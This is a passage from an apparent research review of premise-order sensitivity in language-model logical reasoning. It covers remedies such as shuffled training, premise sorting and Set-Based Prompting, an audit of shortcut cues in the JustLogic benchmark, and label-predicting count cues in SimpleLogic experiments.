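| Model | Facts first | Expression first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 66.7% |

The mask may contribute to the drop for the Qwen models, but it cannot by itself determine the size of the effect, because Mistral-7B did slightly better with the expression first.

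To find where the models process each part of the problem, Chen, Yan and colleagues replaced the internal values for one part with an average and measured the effect on the answer, layer by layer. The facts mattered mostly in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the query in late ones. This sequence was the same for both prompt orders, but the facts had their main effect one or two layers later when the expression came first.

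They also identified attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute attention separately, that seemed to have particular roles. Some link the expression and the query back to the words "True" and "False" in the facts. Disabling 64 of these in Qwen3-14B, with the facts first, shifted the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74 in favour of the wrong one. Disabling 64 heads with no identified role shifted it by 0.04 the other way. The roles were less distinct in the other model families, and in Mistral-7B, disabling heads without a role also impaired the model substantially.

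The common sequence does not explain why order changed accuracy, because Chen, Yan and colleagues analysed only problems that a model answered correctly both in their original form and with a fact changed to reverse the answer. For Qwen3-8B, this left 75.4% of the problems with the facts first and 53.9% with the expression first. The analysis therefore excluded the failures behind the 13-point drop. The model may use the same procedure in both orders and make more mistakes in one, or it may do something else when it fails.

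### Better models keep the orders apart

A model that ignored premise order completely would have the same internal values for every arrangement of a problem. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) found that these values tended to differ more between arrangements in more accurate models.

Tao's problems list values of functions, such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, and ask for G(F(3)). Other chains, such as F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4, serve as distractors. Each of 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters received 100 problems in the same 50 orders, in three settings with different numbers of steps and distractors.

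For every prompt, Tao averaged the model's internal values over all the tokens before it began to answer. This gives one point per prompt in each layer. The 100 problems in a given order form a group, and the measure compares how far apart the groups are with how spread out they are:

SNR = (mean squared distance of group centres from the overall centre) / (mean squared distance of points from their own group's centre).

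If the group centres lie 1 unit from the overall centre and the points typically lie 2 units from their group's centre, the SNR is 1/4. A higher value means that the arrangement stands out more clearly against the differences between problems. Tao averaged the SNR over layers and compared the ranking of the models by SNR with their ranking by accuracy, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones:

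| Steps | Distractor chains | Rank correlation | After controlling for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.47 (*p* = 0.078) |

Larger models tend to do better on both measures, which explains part of the correlation. In the three-step setting, the remaining correlation could be due to chance.

The result shows that a model can do well on reordered problems while still representing the order internally, but not that keeping the orders apart helps. Better training could produce both the good performance and the separation. The 16 models are not independent cases, since seven belong to the Qwen2.5 family. A high SNR could also come from a small spread within the groups instead of a large distance between them. To test for a causal effect, researchers would have to change the order information inside a model and see whether its accuracy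 changes.

The accuracy in this study is an average over all 50 orders, so it doesn't measure flips. A model with high average accuracy could still fail in particular orders, and a weak model could fail equally in all of them. This leaves open whether models with a high SNR are more or less sensitive to order.

### Training on shuffled premises

Adding shuffled copies of the training items can reduce the effect. He and colleagues fine-tuned three models separately on FOLIO, RuleTaker and LogicNLI, using about 1,000 items from each and one shuffled copy per item. They tested each model on the benchmark it was fine-tuned on, with the premises in their published order and shuffled.

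In a second experiment, they trained the models on written solutions and added copies with the steps in a different order. They mapped which steps depend on which and allowed only orders in which every result is derived before it is used.

The table gives average accuracy over the three benchmarks before and after adding the copies. The gap is the accuracy in published order minus the accuracy after shuffling, calculated before rounding:

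| Model | Copies added | Published order | Shuffled | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Shuffled premises | 62.9% → 70.7% | 61.8% → 69.0% | 1.1 → 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | Shuffled premises | 54.9% → 63.1% | 52.9% → 62.6% | 2.0 → 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Shuffled premises | 44.2% → 58.7% | 44.5% → 58.4% | −0.2 → 0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Reordered solutions | 66.5% → 68.6% | 64.7% → 67.5% | 1.8 → 1.1 |
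| Llama-2-13B | Reordered solutions | 64.6% → 66.3% | 61.5% → 63.0% | 3.0 → 3.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Reordered solutions | 65.1% → 68.1% | 62.9% → 67.4% | 2.3 → 0.7 |

Adding shuffled premises to the training data raised accuracy for all three models on all three benchmarks, by 4.6 to 19.2 points, in both the published and the shuffled order. Extra training does not explain the gain, because the advantage remained when He and colleagues compared models after the same number of training steps.

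The claim that this training narrows the gap has much less support. With shuffled premises, the gap shrank for Llama-2-13B, grew for Llama-3-8B and stayed near zero for Mistral-7B. Mistral's small initial gap doesn't show that it is robust. Before the copies were added, the model scored about 25% on LogicNLI, which has four labels, and 53% on RuleTaker, which has two, so it was close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose.

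The gaps are also small compared with the variation between training runs. He and colleagues report gaps of 1.6 and 2.3 points for Llama-3-8B on RuleTaker in two results that appear to use the same recipe. That 0.7-point difference is about as large as the change in the model's average gap. When they restricted training shuffles to narrow bands of τ, accuracy jumped by more than ten points between some neighbouring bands, which is hard to explain by the slight difference in order.

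On RuleTaker, accuracy in the published order rose from 77.3% with one shuffled copy per item to 83.5% with three, then fell to 77.7% with five. With five copies, the model scored 2.2 points higher on shuffled items than on items in the published order.

A larger model may benefit more from combining both kinds of reordering. For Llama-3.3-70B, He and colleagues found that the combination raised average accuracy over reordered solutions alone by 1.2 points in published order and 2.0 points after shuffling. The gap between published and shuffled order therefore fell from 1.2 points to 0.3. For the three smaller models, the combination mostly lowered accuracy.

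The study does not report the number of flips, and smaller gaps would not necessarily mean fewer of them. The evidence so far shows that training on shuffled premises raises scores, but its effect on order sensitivity is uncertain.

### Sorting the premises first

A system can put the premises into a convenient order before the model reasons, instead of training the model to cope with any order. *Premises Reordering in Forward Chaining Improves LLM Symbolic Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper, arranges the premises in the order of a forward proof. A language model then translates the premises and the query into symbols, and a separate logic solver works out the answer. On three benchmarks, this method scored higher than other systems that combine language models with symbolic reasoning.

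Sorting the premises is supposed to help the language model translate them more accurately, because they then introduce each object in sequence. It is also supposed to help the solver's search, although the solver should reach the same verdict whatever the order of its input.

An earlier method, Concise and Organized Perception, connects the facts and rules in a graph, removes those that seem irrelevant and reorders the rest before calling the model. He and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-turbo scored 47.0% on FOLIO with this method, compared with 62.7% and 57.8% with two other methods that do not rely on reordering. The method may depend on premises being easy to link, as they are in generated items. FOLIO's human-written sentences vary more, and removing one needed premise can make an item unsolvable.

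Proof order depends on the proof, so a program that can sort the needed premises into that order has already done much of the reasoning. Sorting is acceptable in a system meant to get right answers, but the system's score measures the sorter and the model together.

Sorting the premises removes order sensitivity only if the sorter returns the same list for every arrangement. A program that follows fixed rules can guarantee this, but a language model used as the sorter may not, because the order of its input can affect its output.

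### Hiding the order from the model

It is also possible to remove the order from what the model receives. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, developed a method called Set-Based Prompting, which works on an existing model. The user marks several pieces of text as a set, and the method makes two changes:

- Every piece starts at the same position number. If the first premise occupies positions 5 to 8, the second also starts at position 5.
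- Tokens in one piece cannot draw on tokens in another. Text after the set can draw on all of them.

Reordering the pieces then changes neither the position numbers nor which tokens can attend to which. McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove that the output is therefore the same in every order. In practice, rounding errors can still cause differences, and Egressy and Stühmer had to run their own version at higher numerical precision to avoid them.

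Egressy and Stühmer explain why shared position numbers alone would not be enough if every token in the prompt could attend to every other. Swapping the conclusions of "If A then B" and "If C then D" gives "If A then D" and "If C then B". Both pairs contain the same words at the same positions, so the model could not tell them apart. Blocking attention between the two rules keeps each condition with its own conclusion.

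McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested the method mainly on multiple-choice questions, treating the answer options as the set. On one benchmark, every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct scored within the range that two different orders produced without the method. On another, they compared accuracy using the method with accuracy in each of the 24 possible orders of four options. With the method, the Llama 2 models did at least as well as in a typical order, but Llama 3 did only as well as in its worst order.

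Accuracy probably drops partly because the model never saw such input in training, and partly because it can no longer use one piece of the set to interpret another. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) address the first cause by fine-tuning a model on prompts in this format, which improved its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Egressy and Stühmer also retrained their models. They report that, across five base models and four multiple-choice datasets, accuracy matched or exceeded the ordinary models' average over different orders.

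These studies used answer options, worked examples and documents, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for logical premises. A model can assess answer options separately, but a proof has to connect the premises. The models that Lin and colleagues trained on forward-order arithmetic passed each result on to the next premise, which Set-Based Prompting would prevent. A model that writes out its proof may do better, because the tokens it writes can draw on all the premises.

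Running an ordinary model on every possible order and taking the most common answer would also make the result independent of order. This is practical for four options, which have 24 orders, but not for twelve premises, which have 479,001,600.

### What each remedy hides from a shuffle test

After any of these changes, accuracy may remain stable when premises are shuffled even if the benchmark is faulty. The reason depends on which change was made.

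Training on shuffled copies weakens an order cue but does not remove it if the originals stay in the training data, as they did for He and colleagues. In the toy benchmark described earlier, the rule that concludes the query comes last in 80% of True items and 30% of False items. Adding one shuffled copy of each item lowers these figures to 45% and 20%. Guessing the label from this rule's position would still be right 62.5% of the time on the mixed training data, compared with 75% on the originals.

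Cues that do not depend on order, such as the number of rules, are just as strong in the shuffled copies, so a model can learn them from the enlarged training set and score well in both orders. Since He and colleagues trained and tested on the same benchmarks, some of the gains in their table could come from such cues.

A sorter hides the published order from the model. If it returns the same list for the original and shuffled versions, the test compares two identical prompts. Sorting can also create a new order cue. An Uncertain item has no proof, so the sorter has to arrange its premises some other way, and a model that sees the sorted list might learn to recognise the difference. This would not affect a logic solver, because its answer depends on the content of the premises.

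With Set-Based Prompting, shuffling the premises cannot change a model's answer, except through rounding errors. A model that answered True to every item would also pass a shuffling test, as would one that used the single-premise cue in the early version of PrOntoQA.

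## An audit of one benchmark: JustLogic

In an appendix to the November 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues shuffled the premises of JustLogic and tested two models. One model's accuracy rose by about three points, and the other's fell by about the same amount. The appendix also describes a rule that scores 79.6% without any reasoning. Both results follow from how the generator builds its items.

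### How the generator builds an item

JustLogic has 7,000 items, of which 1,050 form the test set. They are spread evenly over proof sizes from one to seven, where the proof size is the number of argument forms in the proof. An argument form is a short valid pattern. Modus ponens, for instance, infers B from "If A then B" and A, and disjunctive syllogism infers A from "C or A" and "not C". The generator uses seven such forms and works backward from the conclusion:

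1. It draws a final conclusion and an argument form that yields it.
2. It turns some of the premises into conclusions of further argument forms, until the proof has the required size.
3. It replaces the letters with sentences from GenericsKB, its database of general statements, and expresses "not", "or" and "if" through templates.
4. It writes the query. For a True item this is the conclusion, and for a False item the negation of the conclusion. For an Uncertain item it is another sentence, drawn from outside the argument.

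Suppose the conclusion is B and the proof size is two. B follows by modus ponens from "If A then B" and A. The generator can then derive A from "C or A" and "not C". The paragraph lists "If A then B", "C or A" and "not C", and leaves out A because the model has to derive it. The query is B, "not B" or some unrelated D.

These steps suggest that the generator picks the label independently of the argument. If so, True, False and Uncertain items all get the same kind of paragraph, and no order of the premises is likely to favour one label. The query does depend on the label, because the generator writes it to fit.

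### Shuffled premises and swapped paragraphs

Chen and colleagues ran two controls on all 1,050 test items, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B. In the first, they shuffled the premises within each item. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 2.8 points (a net 29 items), and Llama3-8B's fell by 3.3 points (a net 35 items).

JustLogic does not report how many answers flipped, so it is unclear whether either change is more than noise. By McNemar's test, the gain is significant only if no more than about 218 answers flipped, and the loss only if no more than about 318 did. Sampling alone could cause more flips than either limit allows. If a model gives its usual answer to each item four times in five, about 336 of the 1,050 items will flip between two runs of the same prompt. The appendix reports no repeated runs.

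The paper also reports no classifier trained on order alone. This matters less than it would for other benchmarks, because JustLogic's construction leaves little room for an order cue. The paper also never states the original order of the premises, which is a more serious gap. If they were already in random order, we would expect shuffling to cause only small changes.

The choice of models also limits the result. GPT-4o-mini (51.8%) and Llama3-8B (57.8%) have the lowest scores of the ten models in the paper. Nobody has reported what shuffling does to GPT-5.5, which scores 88.8%.

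In the second control, each query came with the paragraph from a different item. This made Uncertain the correct answer for every item, but the scoring still used the original labels, so a perfect reasoner would score 35.0%, the share of Uncertain items in the test set. GPT-4o-mini answered Uncertain every time and scored 34.95%. Llama3-8B scored 36.95%, or 21 more items than GPT-4o-mini, a difference well within chance.

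The control shows that these two models did not recover the label when the paragraph did not match. Chen and colleagues conclude that the label cannot be recovered in that case, which is too strong, because one of their own shortcut rules scores 66.4% without using the paragraph.

The test also cannot distinguish a model that reasons from one that only matches words. After the swap, the wording of a True or False query no longer appears in the paragraph, so a model that answers Uncertain whenever it fails to find that wording would answer Uncertain on almost every item, as a perfect reasoner would. GPT-4o-mini's behaviour is consistent with either kind of model, and also with a simple bias toward Uncertain, which it answers on 67.7% of the unaltered items.

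### A rule that matches words

The query of a True or False item is the argument's conclusion or its negation, so the sentence inside it must occur somewhere in the premises. The query of an Uncertain item comes from outside the argument, so its sentence usually does not occur there. The longest run of words shared by the query and the paragraph averages 10.4 words for True items, 10.3 for False and 2.5 for Uncertain. The paragraph contains 85% of the query's content words for True items, 83% for False and 29% for Uncertain.

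The shortcut rule combines this difference with the wording of negations:

1. If the query's sentence does not occur in the paragraph, answer Uncertain.
2. If it does occur and the query negates it, answer False.
3. Otherwise, answer True.

Take an invented paragraph: "If otters build dens, then copper conducts heat. It is a fact that otters build dens." Three queries give one item of each class:

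| Query | Label | Sentence in paragraph? | Query negates it? | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is true that copper conducts heat. | True | Yes | No | True |
| The claim that copper conducts heat is false. | False | Yes | Yes | False |
| Copper is a metal. | Uncertain | No | | Uncertain |

The rule gets all three right without using the word "if". It would give the same answers if the first premise were "If copper conducts heat, then otters build dens", although nothing about copper would then follow.

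The rule fails when the conclusion is a negation. For example, "If glaciers melt, then owls hunt at night" and "It is untrue that owls hunt at night" together imply that glaciers do not melt. The query "It is untrue that glaciers melt" is therefore True, but the rule labels it False. Two of the seven argument forms always end in a negation, which probably accounts for many of the rule's errors.

Chen and colleagues tested two versions. One has to judge from the text alone whether the query's sentence occurs. The other looks it up in the generator's own symbols, which is possible because, as the repository from Chen and colleagues documents, the data files list the sentence behind each letter of the argument. They also tried rules and classifiers with less information:

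| Procedure | Overall | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut rule, generator's symbols | 79.6% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 94.6% |
| Shortcut rule, surface text | 71.8% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 85.3% |
| Query-template rule, no paragraph | 66.4% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 62.1% |
| Word classifier, query only | 63.2% | 57.3% | 65.8% | 66.5% |
| Word classifier, paragraph and query | 38.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 42.5% |
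| Always Uncertain | 35.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the symbols, the rule scores higher than seven of the ten models. No model sees the symbols, so the rule's 71.8% score without them is the fairer comparison, and it is still higher than six of the models' scores. The cue's value to a language model may lie between the rule's two scores, because a model can probably recognise a repeated sentence more reliably than simple text matching does.

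The query-template rule relies on a second cue, which is whether the query uses a template such as "It is true that …". The generator always applies a template to True and False queries but often copies an Uncertain query straight from the database. Chen and colleagues found that 94.2% of True queries and 99.1% of False queries use a template, compared with 37.9% of Uncertain ones. Labeling every query without a template Uncertain separates that class from the other two with 84.6% accuracy. GPT-4 had scored close to chance when asked to answer without the premises. The prompt for that test told it to rely on what it already knew, and it apparently did not pick up the template cue from the few examples provided.

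The negation step is itself a cue. With the generator's symbols, the rule would score about 65.6% if it chose between True and False at random, so the wording of negations contributes the other 14 points.

The last classifier in the table was given the paragraph as well as the query, and it did far worse than the classifier given only the query. It weighs individual words and does not record whether the same sentence occurs in both places, so it cannot represent the overlap, and the paragraph's many words seem to have obscured the template cue. An auditor who trained only this classifier would have found 38.4% accuracy, barely above the 35.0% for always answering Uncertain, and might have concluded that the dataset had no spurious cues.

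Reordering the premises cannot affect these cues. Shuffling keeps every sentence in the paragraph and leaves the query unchanged, including its template and any negation. When the rule uses the generator's symbols, it gives each item the same answer in every order, so its accuracy difference is zero and it has no flips. By the usual measures of a shuffle test, it would look more robust than either of the two models.

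### Do the models use the cues?

Accuracy within each class gives some indirect evidence:

| Model | Overall | Uncertain items | True items | False items | Answers that were Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 95.6% | 86.9% | 83.2% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 93.7% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 69.3% | 43.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.9% | 95.2% | 63.0% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
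| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 92.9% | 56.7% | 45.1% | 55.3% |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6% | 96.2% | 54.9% | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 62.0% | 93.6% | 48.4% | 46.5% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 14B (R1 Distill) | 61.7% | 91.8% | 49.2% | 46.5% | 54.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 57.8% | 67.8% | 58.1% | 46.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8% | 94.3% | 25.3% | 32.7% | 67.7% |

Every model does best on Uncertain, the class the overlap cue identifies almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues suggest the two facts are related. They may be, but a model that answers Uncertain whenever it cannot find a proof would also do best on that class.

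The second explanation has more support for GPT-4o-mini. Its answers imply that it called more than half of the True and False items Uncertain, even though their wording appears in the paragraph. The rule with the generator's symbols never makes that mistake. GPT-5.5 seems to fail in the same way, but much less often. About 100 of its 102 errors on True and False items were Uncertain answers, so it rarely confused a conclusion with its negation.

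### Re-scoring where the rule fails

To measure how much the cues had helped, Chen and colleagues re-scored the models on only the items that the rule using the generator's symbols gets wrong. GPT-5.5's score fell from 88.8% to 83.2% and Llama3-70B's from 64.6% to 49.1%, widening the gap between them from 24.2 to 34.1 points. The human participants' score rose from 73.0% to 77.8%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the cues substantially inflate the scores of weaker models but have very little effect on the strongest model's score, and that the human participants did not use them.

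The ten models fit that pattern poorly. Llama3-8B, the second weakest, lost 2.7 points, the smallest loss, while DeepSeek R1, the third strongest, lost 14.6. The rank correlation between a model's weakness and its loss is only about 0.1.

The subset is also small, and its mix of classes is very different. The published accuracies imply the following counts:

| | True | False | Uncertain | Total |
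|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 344 | 339 | 367 | 1,050 |
| Items the rule gets wrong | 97 | 97 | 20 | 214 |

Uncertain items make up 35% of the test set but only 9% of the subset. Since every model does best on Uncertain, every model should lose accuracy on the subset even if the rule's failures had nothing to do with its own. The size of that loss follows from the accuracies by class. For Llama3-70B, the expected score is

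(97 × 54.9% + 97 × 40.1% + 20 × 96.2%) / 214 ≈ 52.1%.

The same calculation for the six models that took the full test gives:

| Model | Whole test set | Expected from the class mix | Actual score where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 86.0% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 77.4% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 54.8% | 55.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6% | 52.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 57.8% | 53.8% | 55.1% |
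| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8% | 35.1% | 43.5% |

The class mix accounts for most of Llama3-70B's loss and all of GPT-4o's. It also predicts a gap of about 34 points between GPT-5.5 and Llama3-70B, so the wider gap is not evidence that the rule had helped one model more than the other. With 214 items, a score has a margin of error of roughly five to seven points, and only GPT-4o-mini's score clearly differs from its expected value by more than that. Its score was higher than expected, whereas reliance on the rule would have made it lower.

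Llama3-8B's small drop in accuracy has the same explanation. It answers Uncertain on 35.0% of items, in line with the true share, and its accuracy on that class is only about 15 points above its average on the other two. Its overall accuracy therefore fell less when most of the Uncertain items dropped out. Only GPT-5.5 has a smaller gap, of about 11 points.

The models may still be using the overlap cue. Their high accuracy on Uncertain could come from it, and the calculation takes that accuracy as given. But the subset is poorly suited to detecting use of the cue. On 194 of the 214 items, the query's sentence does occur in the paragraph, so the overlap correctly rules out Uncertain, and only the negation step points to the wrong answer. Only the other 20 items test whether overlap leads a model to the wrong answer, and the paper does not score them separately.

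Some entries are based on even fewer items. Three models were tested on 350 items and OpenAI o1 on 70, and their published percentages are consistent with subsets of 74 items for the three models and 19 for o1. The human figure comes from 18 participants who answered seven questions each, with three people answering each question set. A score of 77.8% is consistent with 21 correct answers out of 27, which would be nine questions answered by three people each. The 95% interval for that score runs from about 59% to 89%, so people may have done better, worse or equally well where the rule fails.

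### Repairing each cue

The overlap cue would disappear if Uncertain queries came from the argument itself. One way is to keep the conclusion as the query and delete a premise that the proof needs. Deleting "It is a fact that otters build dens" from the otter paragraph makes the query "It is true that copper conducts heat" Uncertain. The query's wording still occurs in the remaining premise, so the shortcut rule would give the wrong answer, True.

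*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (2024) recommends training on items of this kind. In its example, the premises are F and "If F and G, then H", and H does not follow because G is missing. A model trained only on complete proofs may produce H anyway, and this often happened in preliminary experiments. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, also make their undecided items by deleting one premise of a proof. The small models they trained still treated a query as proved after a necessary premise was removed, whatever the mix of training data. Such items can therefore expose models that recognise the parts of a proof without checking that all of them are there.

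JustLogic is well suited to this repair because removing any premise from a True item always changes the correct label to Uncertain. Chen and colleagues checked with truth tables that no True item follows from only some of its premises, so the remaining premises cannot prove the conclusion. They cannot refute it either, because the full set, which proves the conclusion, would then contradict itself, and the check found no contradictory sets.

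Choosing which premise to delete takes some care, because deleting "If otters build dens, then copper conducts heat" would remove the only mention of copper and bring back the overlap cue. Deletion also leaves Uncertain items one premise shorter than other items with the same proof size, so the number of premises could become a new cue. Juran and colleagues match the number of premises across their training sets for a similar reason.

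*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that keeps the number the same. Its generator, ScaleLogic, gives the model several candidate conclusions, each with its own proof. In every proof but one, it either removes a randomly chosen premise or reverses a statement in it, for instance from "Alice is a cat" to "Alice is not a cat". Reversal also keeps nearly all the wording. In JustLogic, however, a reversed premise might allow some other inference, so the label of each new item would have to be confirmed with a truth table.

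As Chen and colleagues point out, drawing Uncertain queries from the paragraph would remove the overlap cue but not the template cue. If those queries still often came without a template, the rule that doesn't use the paragraph could still score 66.4%. The generator should apply the same templates at the same rates to queries of every label. Wang and colleagues do something similar by writing each candidate conclusion as a single statement from predefined templates.

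Even with the other two cues gone, negation would still separate True from False. A rule that answered False to every negated query and True to the rest would get every Uncertain item wrong, but at JustLogic's current rates it would score 46.6%, compared with 35.0% for always answering Uncertain. To remove this advantage, the generator would have to draw negative conclusions as often as affirmative ones, so that half the queries with each label contain a negation.

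Juran and colleagues had to make the same correction in their training data. At first, models seemed to learn more from examples whose long proofs could not be shortened than from examples with shortcuts. But long proofs more often ended in a negated contradiction, and this cue accounted for most of the advantage. After balancing negation within each label and proof length, they found no clear difference across 14 training runs in how well the models distinguished proved queries from refuted ones.

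After these changes, the builders would need to rerun the shortcut rules and train a new classifier on the queries alone, since each repair can introduce a new regularity. The re-scoring leaves open whether models rely on the overlap, but the repaired Uncertain items would test this because they include the query's wording and omit a premise. If a model that now gets 95% of Uncertain items right does much worse on the repaired ones, it has been relying on the overlap.

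## Cues in the size and shape of a problem

The cues in JustLogic, such as the wording that True and False queries share with their premises, come from how its generator writes queries, so its builders could fix them. Other cues follow from how proofs work and appear even in carefully built data.

In a closed-world item with the fact A, the rule "If A then B" and the query D, the label is False because nothing proves D. Adding the rule "If B then D" changes the label to True. No further rule can change it back, because the steps from A to B to D remain valid. Logicians call this property monotonicity. As long as the rules contain no negations, adding a rule can change a label only from False to True. Other things being equal, items with many rules should therefore be True more often than items with few.

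### BERT on two kinds of SimpleLogic data

Zhang and colleagues built SimpleLogic to test whether a trained model would learn to reason or learn cues like this one. Each rule has one to three conditions. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answers. The depth of a True item is the number of steps in its shallowest proof, from 0 to 6. For a False item, depth is how far a search for a proof must go before it fails.

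The rule-first sampling method draws the facts and rules and then computes the label. The label-first method starts from the labels:

1. Arrange the adjectives in layers and assign each one True or False at random.
2. For each adjective above the first layer, draw rules whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same label as the conclusion.
3. Add more random rules, rejecting any that would derive a False adjective from True ones.
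4. State the True adjectives of the first layer as facts, and pick a random query.

Zhang and colleagues generated 80,000 items per depth with each method, trained one BERT model on each dataset, and tested both models on new items of both kinds:

| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
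| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

A model that had learned the rules of logic would be equally accurate whichever program generated the items. Training on both kinds of items did not solve the problem. A model trained on the mixture scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new items from the same mixture, but 55.2% on a variant of the label-first data with more alternative proofs.

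The apparent improvement with depth in the last row of the table is probably due to the labels. *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. In its rule-first test data, the share of False items rises from 35% at depth 2 to 76% at depth 6, so a model that always answered False would beat the 69.2% in the table.

BERT is large enough for the task, so its size does not explain these failures. Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT model with *n* layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most *n* − 2 steps. The standard model has 12 layers, enough for ten steps, and SimpleLogic problems need at most six.

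The proof sets the network's parameters by hand. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer applies every rule whose conditions the earlier layers have established. Each rule has three condition slots, and the network fills any spare ones with a condition that is always true. Attention gives a slot a value of at least 0.8 if its condition has been proved and at most 0.2 if not. Three proved conditions add up to at least 2.4, while two proved and one unproved add up to at most 2.2, so the rule applies only if the sum exceeds a threshold set between those values. Zhang and colleagues programmed this network, and it solved every problem up to depth 10.

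So some setting of the model's parameters implements a correct procedure, but training arrived at other settings. The proof does not show that ordinary training could ever find the correct ones.

### Counts that predict the label

In the rule-first data, 49.9% of the items with 38 rules are True, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. The number of facts is a similar cue, since a fact is in effect a rule without conditions.

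Zhang and colleagues also define a branching factor, which reflects how long the rules are:

branching factor = (number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules).

The length of a rule is the number of adjectives in it, including its conclusion. Suppose an item has the facts A and B and the rules "If A then C" and "If A and B and C then D". The rules have lengths 2 and 4, so the branching factor is (2 + 6)/(2 + 2) = 2. Replacing the longer rule with "If C then D" lowers the branching factor to 1.5. A rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one, so there should be fewer True items when the branching factor is high, and the rule-first data are consistent with this.

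Shuffling the premises does not change the number of rules, the number of facts, or the branching factor, so a shuffle test cannot reveal that a model relies on any of them.

### Balancing the number of rules

A builder can remove a count cue by discarding items until each count has equal numbers of True and False items. In the rule-first data, only about 170 of the 2,322 items with 80 rules are False, so balancing the labels leaves 339 items. At 38 rules, where the labels are already nearly balanced, 6,822 of 6,860 items remain.

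This creates a new problem, because the dataset would now have 20 times as many items with 38 rules as with 80, up from three times as many. To keep the original mix of sizes, the builder must cut every count by the same proportion as the worst one. To keep the original number of items as well, the builder must generate more at the start. If the rarer label makes up a share *m* of the items at the most unbalanced count, the required multiple is

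*k* = 1/(2*m*).

For 80 rules, *m* is 7.3%, so *k* is about 7. Zhang and colleagues generated ten times the usual amount of data, 5.6 million items, and balanced the labels for every rule count up to 80. That range covers 90% of the data, and the process took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. Balancing up to 110 rules would have required more than 100 times the usual amount.

Training on the balanced data raised BERT's score on label-first items at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. This closed about a quarter of the gap to the 99.0% that BERT reaches with label-first training. Enström and colleagues found a smaller gain at the same depth, from 50.0% to 57.2%. The number of rules was therefore one cause of the failure, but most of the failure remained after the data was balanced.

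Zhang and colleagues also tested the original model on balanced rule-first items, where its accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. They argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. But the model trained on balanced data also scored 2.6 points lower on the balanced test, and Enström and colleagues found nearly the same two drops. The balanced items are probably somewhat harder, so reliance on the cue may account for around two-thirds of the original model's 7.2-point drop.

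### Balancing several counts together

The combination of several cues predicts the label better than any one of them, which makes balancing much more expensive. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with one set of values in the rule-first data:

| Items with | Share that are True | Minimum multiple to generate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
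| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

The last row follows from the formula above, since only 0.9% of those items are False and 1/(2 × 0.009) = 55.6. These multiples are minimums because each is based on only one combination of values, and another combination may be less balanced. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such cues from training data is infeasible. They add that some cues may be too complicated for a person to think of, in which case nobody would know to balance them.

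### Training on one proof step at a time

Enström and colleagues left the cues in the data and changed what the model had to predict. They used BART, a pre-trained language model of about BERT's size that can write text. Their first version, WP-BART, learned to write out a whole proof ending in True or False. The second, SIP-BART, works in a loop with a symbolic checker:

1. BART reads the rules, the facts and the query. It writes either one rule to apply next, or a final True or False.
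2. If BART proposes a rule, the checker verifies that its conditions are among the facts. If they are, it adds the conclusion to the facts. If not, it asks BART to try again.
3. The loop continues until BART gives a final answer or reaches 100 rounds.

The table compares these versions with the BERT classifier, averaged over all depths:

| Training data | Test data | BERT, label only | WP-BART, whole proofs | SIP-BART, single steps |
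|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 98.5% | 84.5% | 99.99% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 84.7% | 75.2% | 99.99% |
| Balanced rule-first | Label-first | 87.5% | 83.2% | 99.99% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 75.0% | 80.6% | 99.87% |

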